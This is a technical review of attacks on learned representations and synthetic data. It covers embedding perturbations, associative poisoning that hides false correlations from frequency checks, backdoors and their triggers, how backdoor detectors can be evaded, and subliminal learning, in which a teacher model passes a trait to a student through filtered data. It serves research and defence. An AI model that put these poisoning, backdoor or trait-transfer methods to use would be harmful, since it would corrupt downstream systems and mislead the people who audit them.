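# Attacks on learned representations and on synthetic data generation

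## Encoders, generators and what an attacker might want from them

Adversarial machine learning studies how people can deliberately make learning systems fail and how to prevent it. Much of the field developed through work on classifiers, programs that assign an input to a category. In the standard example, adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon.

Many applications now rely on two other kinds of model. An *encoder* turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into a list of numbers that other programs use. A *generator* produces new images, table rows or text resembling its training data. Generator output that people use in place of real data, or in addition to it, is called *synthetic data*. A model that takes an encoder's numbers as its input, or learns from a generator's output, is a *downstream model*. An attacker who corrupts an encoder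 or generator can damage every model downstream of it without tampering with those models directly.

### What an encoder does

An encoder turns each input into a list of numbers called the input's *embedding*, or representation. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) uses image encoders whose embeddings hold between 384 and 1,536 numbers. One of these numbers on its own usually means nothing to a person. An embedding is informative because of its position relative to others, since training places inputs with similar content close together and unrelated ones further apart. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which treats two embeddings as arrows from a common origin and takes the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite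 directions.

This geometry is why one encoder can do several jobs. To classify a photograph of a dog on a lawn, a program needs only a very simple rule that separates the region of dog embeddings from the region of cat embeddings. To search with the photograph, a program looks up the stored images whose embeddings are nearest to its own. Segmentation, which marks every pixel as dog, grass or sky, needs finer detail. Many current image encoders divide the picture into small square patches and produce an embedding for each patch as well as for the whole, so a small added program can label the picture patch by patch. For captioning, a language model takes in the patch embeddings as if they were words and writes a sentence. PaliGemma, a model that *Dithering Defense* (2026) used in its tests, works this way, with an image encoder named SigLIP feeding a language model named Gemma.

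Engineers often keep the encoder *frozen*, meaning that they train only the small added part and leave the encoder's parameters unchanged. *IRIS* (2026) covered nine tasks this way, from classification to depth estimation and pose, with one small linear part for each. One reason to freeze the encoder is that it saves computation, and *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a single pass through a frozen encoder can serve many tasks. Another is that adapting the encoder to one task spoils it for the others, as *PMT* (2026) notes for segmentation. The drawback is that every application inherits the encoder's weaknesses, and the usual way of hardening a model, training it on attacked examples, would mean retraining the whole of a system like PaliGemma.

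Some encoders come closer than others to working for every task. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) dropped two well-known encoders, SimCLR and SimSiam, because their embeddings were too poor for segmentation or depth estimation. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a single network contained good features for every task they tried, but at different layers for different tasks.

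### Contrastive learning

Photographs are not labelled with correct embeddings, so training needs another signal. Contrastive learning uses pairs of items, pulling their embeddings together if the items belong together and pushing them apart if they do not.

The version for images alone comes from Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, who named it SimCLR. They take a batch of $N$ images and make two altered copies, or views, of each one by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. That gives $2N$ views. The encoder embeds them all, and a small extra network, which they throw away after training, turns each embedding into a vector $z$. For view $i$, whose partner from the same image is view $j$, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

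$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, the sum runs over the other $2N-1$ views in the batch, and $\tau$, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The fraction is the partner's share of the total. Suppose the batch has two images, and so four views, and $\tau$ is 0.5. If the partner has similarity 0.9 and the two views of the other image have 0.1 each, the partner's share is about 0.71 and the loss about 0.34. If all three have similarity 0.1, the share falls to a third and the loss rises to about 1.10. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce the loss over millions of such comparisons.

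An encoder can lower this loss by using any cue that distinguishes views of the same picture from views of different pictures, even if the cue has nothing to do with what the picture shows. Chen and colleagues found a harmless example. Their encoder learned poorly when cropping was the only distortion, and they suspected that it was matching views by colour, since two crops of one photograph tend to share colours. Distorting the colours removed this shortcut, but an attacker can try to introduce a new one.

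CLIP, the model introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), replaces the second view with a caption. An image encoder and a text encoder learn together, and a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs gives an $N \times N$ table of similarities in which only the $N$ entries on the diagonal are true pairs. The loss has the same form as above, computed along the rows (matching each image to its caption) and down the columns (matching each caption to its image), then averaged. CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs collected from the internet. It can classify images into categories it wasn't trained to recognize by embedding each category's name and picking the one nearest to the image's embedding. This *zero-shot* classification reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

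Neither loss uses labels. Both take the pairing as given, and for CLIP, the people who posted the images and text online decided which went together.

### Generators and synthetic data

An autoencoder consists of an encoder that compresses an input into a short embedding and a decoder that produces an approximate reconstruction of the input from it. Training penalises the difference between the input and the reconstruction. In the variational autoencoder (VAE), a second penalty keeps the embeddings close to a simple known distribution, usually a bell curve in many dimensions. The decoder can then be used as a generator, because decoding a random point from that distribution produces a new sample that looks like the training data.

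A generative adversarial network (GAN) sets two networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into samples, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a sample $x$ is real. Training looks for

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

so that $D$ gets better at spotting fakes while $G$ gets better at passing them off. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data*, point out that the discriminator has done its work once training ends, and the user can discard it.

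Diffusion models are trained using a fixed procedure that repeatedly adds a little random noise to an image until only noise is left. The network learns to undo one step at a time. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, works this way. Most text generators instead predict each next piece of text from the pieces before it.

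People train on the output of such models for several reasons. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, cite the shrinking supply of fresh human data. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, cite privacy. A hospital that cannot share its scans may be able to share artificial ones that resemble them. Synthetic data can also supply descriptions that nobody has had time to write. Bolya and colleagues built a video captioner on an early version of their encoder, used it to help caption 22 million videos, and trained the encoder further on the captioned videos. A fault in either the encoder or the generated data can then spread to the other.

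### Three points of access

After training, an attacker may control an input, such as a picture uploaded to a search engine. A *test-time perturbation* is a small change to one input that alters how the model represents it. The attacker doesn't need any influence over training. The perturbation is easier to find with access to the model's weights (the numbers set by training), which anyone can download for many popular encoders.

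An attacker may control some of the data before or during training. *Poisoning* means changing training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wishes. The *poison rate* is the share of the training data that the attacker has changed or added. Mohus and colleagues list several ways to poison data: contributing to an open collection, slipping samples into a crowdsourced one, releasing a poisoned dataset, or using insider access.

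Finally, an attacker can train or alter a model and then publish its weights for others to use. *DEFUSE* (2026), which proposes a defence for encoders, assumes an attacker who fully controls the data, architecture and training and releases the finished model on a public platform.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists attacker capabilities that include control of test data, training data, the model and source code, as well as the ability to send queries. It also distinguishes attackers who can change the labels of training examples from those who cannot, a distinction that does not apply to encoders trained on unlabelled data. Some attacks need two of these capabilities. For example, a backdoor planted through training data has no effect until the attacker can also influence an input.

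### What the attacker is after

NIST sorts attackers' aims into breaking a system's availability, violating its integrity and compromising privacy. Most of what follows on encoders and generators would fall under "integrity", so a finer list is more useful.

The crudest aim is general degradation. Pulfer and colleagues change an image so that its embedding moves as far as possible from the original, without targeting a particular task. In their example, one altered image misleads both a classifier and a segmentation program, whereas a perturbation built against one task tends to do less harm to others.

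A more precise attacker moves an input to a chosen place in embedding space. *Adversarial examples for generative models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes a scenario in which two people with copies of the same autoencoder save bandwidth by sending each other embeddings instead of pictures. The attacker alters a kitten picture and puts it on a web page. The sender still sees a kitten and passes on its embedding, but the receiver's decoder turns that embedding into something else, such as a request to send money to the attacker's account. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) extends the idea across media by altering an image or a sound until its embedding lies close to that of any text or other input the attacker chooses. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) reduced the success of such attacks on one encoder, ImageBind, to near zero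 by first passing inputs through a generative model.

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, the *trigger*. Mohus and colleagues describe an attack on a model that converts one image into another. The attacker put red traffic lights into the training inputs and green ones into the matching outputs, so the model learned to turn red lights green. The model's outputs look normal for street scenes without a red light.

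Other attackers leave individual samples unaltered and change how attributes correlate across the dataset. Mohus and colleagues give the example of a collection of celebrity faces with tags for "male" and "high cheekbones". Originally, 42% of the faces are male, and about three in ten of those have high cheekbones. An attacker can swap images in and out until every male face has high cheekbones and almost no female face does, without changing the overall share of either tag. A generator that learns this collection faithfully will reproduce the false correlation. This extreme version of the attack requires replacing 58% of the images, which would be difficult for an attacker. Smaller changes produce weaker correlations.

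An attacker may also want to bias a system against a group. For example, the attacker could get a face encoder to place all members of one minority so close together that downstream models can hardly tell them apart. Recognition errors would then fall mostly on that group, and if the group is small, average accuracy would barely change.

The attacker may also want training data to leak. Poisoning a hospital's model, for example, might make it easier to tell whether a particular patient's record was in the training set. Attempting to tell this is called *membership inference*, and it can also work on a model that nobody has tampered with. *Embedding inversion*, which rebuilds an input from its embedding, does not require tampering either. *DEFUSE* uses such reconstruction as a defence, to spot backdoored inputs.

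Finally, an attacker might want to pass a trait on to a *student*, a model trained on data generated by another model, its *teacher*. Xie and Hu describe an experiment in which researchers gave a teacher a preference for owls and had it generate data with no connection to owls. A student trained on that data came to prefer owls too, even after the data was filtered. This is *subliminal learning*, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that has no visible connection with that trait. The researchers did not observe it when teacher and student came from different starting models. A preference for owls is harmless, but an attacker could choose a harmful trait instead.

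*Model collapse* is the decline of generators trained over and over on generated data, and it happens without an attacker.

### Why a classifier's error rate does not carry over

Researchers can easily score an attack on a classifier by counting wrong answers, but an embedding has no correct label. They can measure how far an attack moves it, but how much that movement matters depends on the task the embedding is used for. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that attacks on an encoder's embeddings did more harm to classification and retrieval, while attacks on its internal attention layers did more harm to captioning, segmentation and depth estimation.

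Attaching a classifier to the embedding and counting its errors can give a misleading measure of an attack's success. Kos and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits so that the attached classifier's accuracy fell to 0% and it always predicted the digit they had targeted. Yet when the decoder turned the same embeddings back into images, many did not show that digit. They could not run this attack on faces, which have no natural classes. Classification can be a poor guide even without an attacker. Among the encoders that *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compared, those with better zero-shot classification performed worse as the frozen front end of a language model.

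A generator asked for a face can return countless acceptable results, and as Sun and colleagues note, its output comes with no label or confidence score to check. If a thousand generated men all have high cheekbones, that is a fault, but it shows only in the set as a whole because each face is acceptable on its own.

Researchers therefore use substitutes. *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Mohus and Li, 2023) reviewed 86 papers, 25 of them on autoencoders. Of those 25, 60% evaluated attacks by some distance between samples and 56% by counting successes and failures, often using a downstream classifier, and some did both. Three measures recur in this field, and each has flaws.

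*Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's chosen result appears. *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID) measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones by comparing their embeddings, and a lower score means the sets are closer. *Train on synthetic, test on real* means training a model on synthetic data and measuring its accuracy on real data.

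## What mathematical proofs establish

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, while an experiment covers only the models tested. The practical value of a proof therefore depends on how many real systems meet its assumptions. The proofs below concern false correlations in training data, the detection of backdoored encoders, and traits that pass from a teacher model to a student.

### Changing a correlation without changing any frequency

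*Associative poisoning* is the name that Mohus and colleagues give to attacks like the earlier one on the celebrity faces, which change how often two features occur together. They prove that such an attack can leave each feature's own frequency exactly as it was. Let $a$ be the share of samples with neither feature, $b$ the share with only feature 2, $c$ the share with only feature 1, and $d$ the share with both. The attacker picks a number $\varepsilon$ and changes the four shares like this:

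| | Without feature 2 | With feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feature 1 | $a+\varepsilon$ | $b-\varepsilon$ | $a+b$ |
| With feature 1 | $c-\varepsilon$ | $d+\varepsilon$ | $c+d$ |
| Total | $a+c$ | $b+d$ | 1 |

Every row and every column gains $\varepsilon$ in one cell and loses it in the other, so the totals don't change. Someone who checks only how common each feature is will find nothing wrong. A positive $\varepsilon$ makes the features occur together more often, and a negative $\varepsilon$ makes them occur together less often. The only limit on $\varepsilon$ is that no share can fall below zero.

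The correlation does change. For yes/no features, Mohus and colleagues measure it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the features always occur together, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if each occurs exactly where the other does not. After the attack it equals

$$\frac{(a+\varepsilon)(d+\varepsilon)-(b-\varepsilon)(c-\varepsilon)}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}=\frac{ad-bc+\varepsilon}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

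In the numerator, the two $\varepsilon^2$ terms cancel and the remaining terms in $\varepsilon$ add up to $\varepsilon(a+b+c+d)$, which equals $\varepsilon$ because $a+b+c+d=1$. The denominator contains only the totals, which don't depend on $\varepsilon$. The correlation therefore changes linearly with $\varepsilon$.

CelebA, the collection those faces come from, provides a real example. About 0.26 of the faces are women without high cheekbones, 0.29 are men without them, 0.32 are women with them, and 0.13 are men with them. Here $ad-bc$ is −0.059 and the denominator is 0.2455, so the correlation is about −0.24. (Mohus and colleagues report −0.25; the difference is probably due to rounding.) The largest possible $\varepsilon$ is 0.29, because no men without high cheekbones then remain. The shares become 0.55, 0, 0.03 and 0.42, and the correlation is 0.231 divided by 0.2455, or about 0.94.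 Men still make up 42% of the faces, and 45% of the faces still have high cheekbones.

The attacker has to replace a share $2\varepsilon$ of the dataset, so this case needs a poison rate of 58%. Smaller changes need a lower rate. Setting $\varepsilon = bc-ad$ always makes the two features independent, by another theorem in the paper. In CelebA, $bc-ad$ is 0.059, so replacing about 12% of the images removes the original correlation, and replacing about 24% reverses it.

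CelebA is also close to the case where an attacker must replace the most records to change the correlation by a given amount. The denominator is largest, at 0.25, when each feature occurs in half the samples. It shrinks as the features become rarer, so the same $\varepsilon$ changes the correlation more. Suppose that 1% of the patients in a medical dataset have a certain diagnosis and that half the patients are men, whether or not they have the diagnosis. An attacker who sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.005, and so replaces 1% of the records, can produce a dataset in which every patient with the diagnosis is a man. The correlation rises only from 0 to about 0.1, but a generator that learned this dataset faithfully would never produce a woman with the diagnosis.

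The paper contains a similar theorem for *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one feature tells you about the other and is zero only if they are independent. If the features start out independent, an attack in either direction increases their mutual information, but few real features start out that way. In CelebA, mutual information would first fall to zero before rising. The paper's extension to three or more features relies on the same theorem. It applies the two-feature attack separately within groups of samples that agree on every other feature, but features within such a group may not be independent either. When features do not start out independent, the argument guarantees a higher correlation but not higher mutual information.

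For features that take a range of values, such as the average redness and greenness of an image, the attacker swaps values between samples. If sample $i$ has more red than sample $j$ but less green, exchanging their green values raises the covariance by $\frac{1}{n}(X_i-X_j)(Y_j-Y_i)$, where $X$ is red, $Y$ is green and $n$ is the number of samples. The averages and variances do not change. An attacker who keeps swapping until the samples have the same order by red as by green reaches the highest correlation these values allow.

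### What the proof assumes about the attacker and the defender

The algebra treats a sample as having only two features, but an attacker who replaces whole photographs also brings in whatever else the new ones show. Let $s_a$, $s_b$, $s_c$ and $s_d$ be the shares of smiling faces in the four groups. The attack changes the overall share of smiling faces by $\varepsilon(s_a+s_d-s_b-s_c)$, which will rarely be exactly zero. The proof shows that the frequencies of the two chosen features stay the same, but checking a third feature might still reveal the attack.

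The attacker also needs enough suitable samples. The largest version of the CelebA attack requires 35,085 additional pictures of men with high cheekbones, but the whole collection of roughly 200,000 images contains only about 26,000 such pictures. The attacker would have to repeat images, which is easy to notice, or find or fabricate new ones. Mohus and colleagues suggest editing single features with methods like those behind deepfakes, but acknowledge that this could leave detectable traces.

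The paper on associative poisoning also argues that detecting the attack is infeasible in practice, but this claim is too strong. The argument ranks attacks by how much information about the clean dataset a simple detector needs. If an attack changes the number of samples, the detector needs only the original number. If it changes how common a feature is, the detector needs one frequency per feature. For associative poisoning, it needs a figure for every pair of features. The paper says the computation grows "exponentially" with the number of features, but its own formula shows that it grows with the square of that number. CelebA has 40 labelled attributes, which make 780 pairs. Checking all of them on the 121,599 training images takes about 95 million simple operations, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The paper's proposed defence begins with the same computation.

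The argument is stronger for features that nobody has labelled. An attacker could link a diagnosis to the make of the scanner or the lighting in the room, and a check of labelled pairs would miss it. Even for labelled features, a defender who has only the poisoned dataset does not know the original correlations. The proposed defence flags unusually strong associations, but many genuine associations are strong too. A correlation of 0.1, as in the medical example, would hardly stand out.

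### Detecting a backdoor by comparing encoders

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof that favours the defender. The defender checks a suspect encoder against several trusted *reference encoders*. The approach draws on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a conjecture that large models come to represent the world in similar ways even when trained separately. If the conjecture is right, the encoders' embeddings of one image should fit together, and a suspect embedding that does not fit the rest is a warning sign.

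The defender scores the fit with a number called the *energy*, which is low for embeddings that fit. Write $S$ for the suspect encoder's embedding and $R$ for the references' embeddings. The ideal energy is $-\log p(S \mid R)$, a measure of how surprising $S$ is to someone who has seen $R$. (Adding any term that depends on $R$ alone makes no difference to what follows.) The proof compares two situations. In a *matched* pair, $S$ and $R$ come from the same image. In a *mismatched* pair, $S$ comes from some other image, picked at random. The average energies then differ by

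$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[E]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[E]=I(S;R)+\mathbb{E}_R\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_S\,\|\,P_{S\mid R})\big]$$

Here $I(S;R)$ is the mutual information between the embeddings. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is never negative, so the gap is at least as large as the mutual information.

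The proof subtracts the average surprise for matched pairs from the average for mismatched pairs. For matched pairs, the average is the conditional entropy $H(S \mid R)$, the uncertainty about $S$ that remains for someone who knows $R$. For mismatched pairs, $R$ describes the wrong image, so the average is the full uncertainty $H(S)$ plus a penalty for expecting the wrong thing, which is the Kullback–Leibler term. The difference is the mutual information, $H(S)-H(S \mid R)$, plus the penalty. The proof requires all these quantities to be finite, which Chen and colleagues ensure by assuming a little noise in the embeddings.

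A further proposition bounds how often the detector misclassifies individual images, which the gap between averages alone doesn't determine. Let $\gamma$ be the gap for the energy function the defender actually uses. Assume that $\gamma$ is positive and that energies scatter around their averages no more widely than a bell curve with standard deviation $\kappa$. If the defender puts the threshold halfway between the two averages, the detector misses at most a share $\exp(-\gamma^2/8\kappa^2)$ of mismatched embeddings and wrongly flags at most the same share of matched ones. This bound is about one in 3,000 for $\gamma = 8\kappa$ and 14% for $\gamma = 4\kappa$. For $\gamma = 2\kappa$ it is 61%, which is higher than the 50% error rate of random guessing.

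Chen and colleagues note that the condition on scatter holds automatically if the energy stays between two fixed limits, with $\kappa$ equal to half the distance between them. This is correct, but the resulting guarantee is almost useless to the defender. The gap cannot be wider than the distance between the limits, so $\gamma$ is at most $2\kappa$ and the bound never drops below 61%. Their appendix gives a sharper bound on the chance that a random mismatched embedding gets a higher energy than a random matched one, but in this case it can guarantee at most 63%, where guessing gives 50%. A useful guarantee requires energies that cluster tightly around their averages, and the defender has to measure whether they do.

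A bigger problem is that a bad embedding in the proof is the embedding of another image chosen at random. Chen and colleagues describe an attacker who chooses a class and uses a trigger to move an image in among that class's embeddings. If the attacker drew the target at random from the clean embeddings, the result would hold on average over the possible targets. But an attacker can pick a target that the references make plausible.

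A made-up example shows how much this can matter. A third of the images show dogs, a third cats and a third trucks, and the encoders often confuse dogs with cats. When the references indicate a dog, a clean suspect encoder produces a dog embedding 58% of the time, a cat embedding 40% of the time and a truck embedding 2% of the time. For cats, the dog and cat figures are swapped. For trucks, 96% of the embeddings are truck embeddings and 2% belong to each of the animals. Using natural logarithms, the average energy is 0.57 for matched pairs and 2.07 for mismatched ones, so the halfway threshold is 1.32. The gap between the two averages is 1.50, which exceeds the mutual information of 0.53, as the proof requires. The detector catches a trigger that turns dogs into trucks, because the energy is $-\log 0.02$, or 3.91, but it misses one that turns dogs into cats, because the energy is only 0.92.

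The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the references. When Chen and colleagues put the backdoor into all four of their references, the attack succeeded every time. Their detector did well against most of the existing backdoors they tried, but the evidence for this comes only from tests, because the propositions do not cover a backdoor with a chosen target.

### Why imitation can pass on a trait

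Cloud, Le and colleagues introduced subliminal learning in 2025, published the work in *Nature* in 2026, and proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. In the theorem, a teacher and a student start with the same weights, and the teacher then trains on some objective. The student takes one small step towards reproducing the teacher's outputs on any inputs, even ones unrelated to that objective. If those outputs reflect any of the teacher's change, the step also brings the student closer to the teacher on that objective.

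Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate the core of the theorem in a form that makes the main step easy to follow. Let $\Delta$ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights. Let $J$ be the table of sensitivities (the Jacobian) that records how much each output moves when each weight moves a little, on the inputs that the student trains on. For a small change, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. Gradient descent, the standard method of training, then moves the student's weights by $\alpha J^\top J\Delta$, where $\alpha$ is a small positive number. To see whether this step goes the teacher's way, multiply it by $\Delta$:

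$$\Delta^\top\big(\alpha J^\top J\Delta\big)=\alpha\,\|J\Delta\|^2\;\ge\;0$$

The right-hand side is a squared length, which cannot be negative. The inputs affect only $J$, and the inequality holds for every $J$, so it holds for any inputs. If the teacher's change was a small step of gradient descent, $\Delta$ points in the direction that lowers the teacher's loss fastest. A small enough student step with a positive component in that direction also lowers the teacher's loss.

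In an example model with two weights, training raised the teacher's first weight by 0.1 and its second by 0.2. On the student's data the model has a single output, which rises by 3 for each unit of the first weight and falls by 1 for each unit of the second. The teacher's output is therefore higher than the student's by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. To close this gap, gradient descent raises the student's first weight by an amount proportional to 0.3 and lowers the second by an amount proportional to 0.1. The second weight moves the wrong way, but the step overall still goes in the teacher's direction, since 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, which is the square of the difference in output.

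Suppose the output rises by 2 instead of 3 for each unit of the first weight. The teacher's two changes then cancel out, so teacher and student give the same output and the student learns nothing. The theorem allows this, because zero satisfies the inequality. "Any data" means that no choice of data makes the first step go against the teacher, although some choices pass nothing on.

Zhang and Chen show how much this depends on the network. Starting from a clean model, they trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in small pictures of clothes. They then trained a student, starting from the same clean model, to copy only the teacher's outputs for handwritten digits. With a narrow, fully connected network, the student made the teacher's mistake about 41% as often as the teacher did. With convolutional networks, a type widely used for images, the student almost never learned the mistake,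 because hardly any of the relevant change in the teacher's weights affected its outputs for digits.

The derivation also assumes that the student learns to match the teacher's outputs directly. A language model trained on its teacher's text gets only samples from the teacher's probabilities, and after filtering, the samples no longer follow those probabilities.

### From the proofs to trained networks

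None of these proofs covers the full training of a full-size network. The proof for associative poisoning covers only the dataset, and the generators that Mohus and colleagues trained on poisoned data reproduced only part of the false correlation. The energy gap is proved for an ideal energy function, but a defender has to use a trained approximation. The imitation theorem covers one small step, but training takes many, and after the first step the student has left the shared starting point and $J$ is different. Zhang and Chen found that students learned more as the teacher moved further from the start, but less once it had moved very far.

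Researchers have made the most progress in closing this gap for imitation, partly through a small experiment by Cloud and colleagues. A teacher network and a student network each have ten outputs for the ten digits and a few spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to read digits using the ten digit outputs. The student learns only to reproduce the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise, yet it gains some ability to read digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) works out how a training step on a noise image changes this student's answer for a real digit.

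Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, ran the experiment 100 times. Throughout the student's training, they compared the direction that would most improve its imitation with the direction that would most improve its reading of digits. The two directions agreed slightly on 78% of the steps. The average cosine between them was 0.0075, which means they were nearly at right angles. Even so, the students reached an average accuracy of 55% on digits, compared with about 10% for guessing. When they removed the small shared component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the students copied the spare outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the mechanism in the theorem keeps working over many steps, at least in a network this small.

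For language models, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, attempt a theorem about many steps. They give the teacher an instruction that creates a trait, such as a love of owls, and define a response's *preference gap* as the log-probability a model assigns to it under that instruction, minus the average log-probability it assigns under neutral instructions. They prove that the average preference gap of the teacher's own responses is zero or positive, because it is a mean of Kullback–Leibler divergences. So if the instruction changes the teacher's output at all, the output carries a statistical trace of the trait, even if no single response reveals it. The proof covers everything the teacher generates, but a filter could in principle remove the responses that carry the trace.

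Their theorem about training is weaker. It splits the student's total movement towards the trait after $T$ steps into a signal $S_T$, which comes from the preference gaps, and a remainder $N_T$. If $S_T$ is larger than the size of $N_T$, the student has moved towards the trait. This follows from defining $N_T$ as all the movement not included in the signal, and the theorem doesn't predict how large either term will be. Liu and colleagues therefore measured the correlation between a response's preference gap and the effect of one training step on that response, which was only 0.05 to 0.27. When they sorted responses into ten groups by preference gap and trained one student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and its student's movement was 0.77 to 0.85. Small effects do seem to build up, but some of the increase in correlation is expected because group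 averages are less noisy than single responses.

The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, and researchers disagree about whether subliminal learning happens under it in language models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports transfer with Adam, a common method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, but none with plain gradient descent. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, got transfer with plain gradient descent after raising the learning rate well above what Adam needs.

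The theorem shows that a shared starting point is enough for transfer, to first order, if the outputs reveal the teacher's change, but not that transfer requires one. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it does, because teacher and student must turn biases into the same statistical quirks, and there is no reason to expect this of separately initialised networks. Tang and colleagues nevertheless found transfer between models with different initial weights, training data, sizes and architectures, though it was much weaker. Among students that beat every control, the median gain in the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal was 35 percentage points when the models were identical and 0.8 when both the initial weights and the order of the training data differed. A developer who picks a student with a different starting point from its teacher's can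 therefore expect less transfer, but has no proof that there will be none.

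## Experiments that alter an input to change its embedding

The proofs above all involve training in some way, but test-time perturbations do not. Researchers have tested these perturbations on images since at least 2017, and more recently on text search.

### Making an autoencoder rebuild the wrong picture

Kos and colleagues wanted an autoencoder to take in one picture and rebuild another. They tried three attacks, each of which searches for a small change to the picture that makes some error as small as possible. In the classifier attack, the error comes from a classifier attached to the embedding, which should name the attacker's chosen digit. In the decoder attack, it is the difference between the rebuilt picture and the one the attacker wants. The latent attack works on the embedding alone. If $x$ is the original picture, $f$ the encoder and $z_t$ the embedding of the target picture,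 the attack looks for the altered picture $x^*$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\|x-x^*\|+\|z_t-f(x^*)\|$$

The first term keeps the picture close to the original, the second brings its embedding close to the target's, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

The latent attack did best overall. On photographs of house numbers, with zero as the target, about 85 of 100 rebuilt pictures were convincing zeros, compared with about 5 of 100 for the decoder attack. The latent attack was also more than three times as fast, because it doesn't run the decoder at every step of the search. On faces, both attacks worked, and the decoder attack gave slightly better results. The classifier attack did worst, because fooling the classifier often failed to change the decoder's output. Random noise of the same size left the rebuilt digits almost unchanged, so the damage came from the direction of the change,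 not its size.

None of the rebuilt digits counted as an 8 when the target was the embedding of one particular handwritten 8, but between 12% and 100% did, depending on the original digit, when the target was the average embedding of all the 8s in the training set. The changes were not always subtle. Of twelve altered house numbers that the paper shows, two already look like zeros to a person and two more can be read either way.

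### Attacking an encoder without knowing its use

Kos and colleagues also tried to push an embedding away from its original position without giving it a target. This usually failed, because the distance can grow without limit and the search doesn't settle on a reasonable picture. The attack that Pulfer and colleagues published in 2025 avoids the problem by fixing a pixel budget in advance and by using cosine similarity, which cannot fall below −1. If $x_o$ is the original picture and $x_a$ the altered one, the attack looks for

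$$\min_{x_a}\ \cos\big(f(x_a)-\mu,\; f(x_o)-\mu\big)$$

while changing no pixel value by more than 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Nothing in the formula refers to a classifier, a caption or any other use of the embedding.

The vector $\mu$ is the average embedding of a sample of ordinary pictures. Subtracting it matters because some encoders place all their embeddings far from the origin, on the same side. Suppose the average is (10, 0) and two pictures have the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, so they look nearly identical. Subtracting the average gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine similarity is −1. This centring helped the attack only a little, lowering the accuracy that remained afterwards by at most three percentage points on the four encoders tested.

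The main tests used DINOv2, a family of image encoders trained without labels. Pulfer and colleagues froze the smallest version, ViT-S, and trained one simple program to classify its embeddings and another to segment pictures with them. They compared their attack with task-specific attacks, which use the classifier or the segmentation program directly. All the altered pictures had a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 2.55 steps per pixel value. The segmentation score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the kinds of object.

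| Attack on DINOv2 ViT-S | Classification accuracy (%) | Segmentation score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Whole-picture embedding | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Patch embeddings | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| Specific to the classifier | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Specific to the segmentation program | 40.6 | 9.2 |

Ordinary damage did far less harm. Blurring left classification accuracy at 94.5%, and strong JPEG compression left it at 95.8%.

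To express how close the general attack comes to a specialised one, Pulfer and colleagues define its *relative efficiency* as

$$\eta = 100\times\frac{\text{score under the general attack}-\text{score without attack}}{\text{score under the task-specific attack}-\text{score without attack}}$$

For the attack on patch embeddings and the segmentation task, this is (11.6 − 81.4) / (9.2 − 81.4), or 97%. An attacker who knows nothing about the segmentation program therefore does almost as much damage as one who has a copy of it. The measure depends on how good the specialised attack is. On the next larger DINOv2 encoder it was 102%, so the specialised attack had not found the worst possible change.

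The table also qualifies the claim that task-specific attacks do little harm to other tasks. The attack on the segmentation program left the classifier with 40.6% accuracy, but the attack on the classifier damaged segmentation 85% as much as the segmentation attack did.

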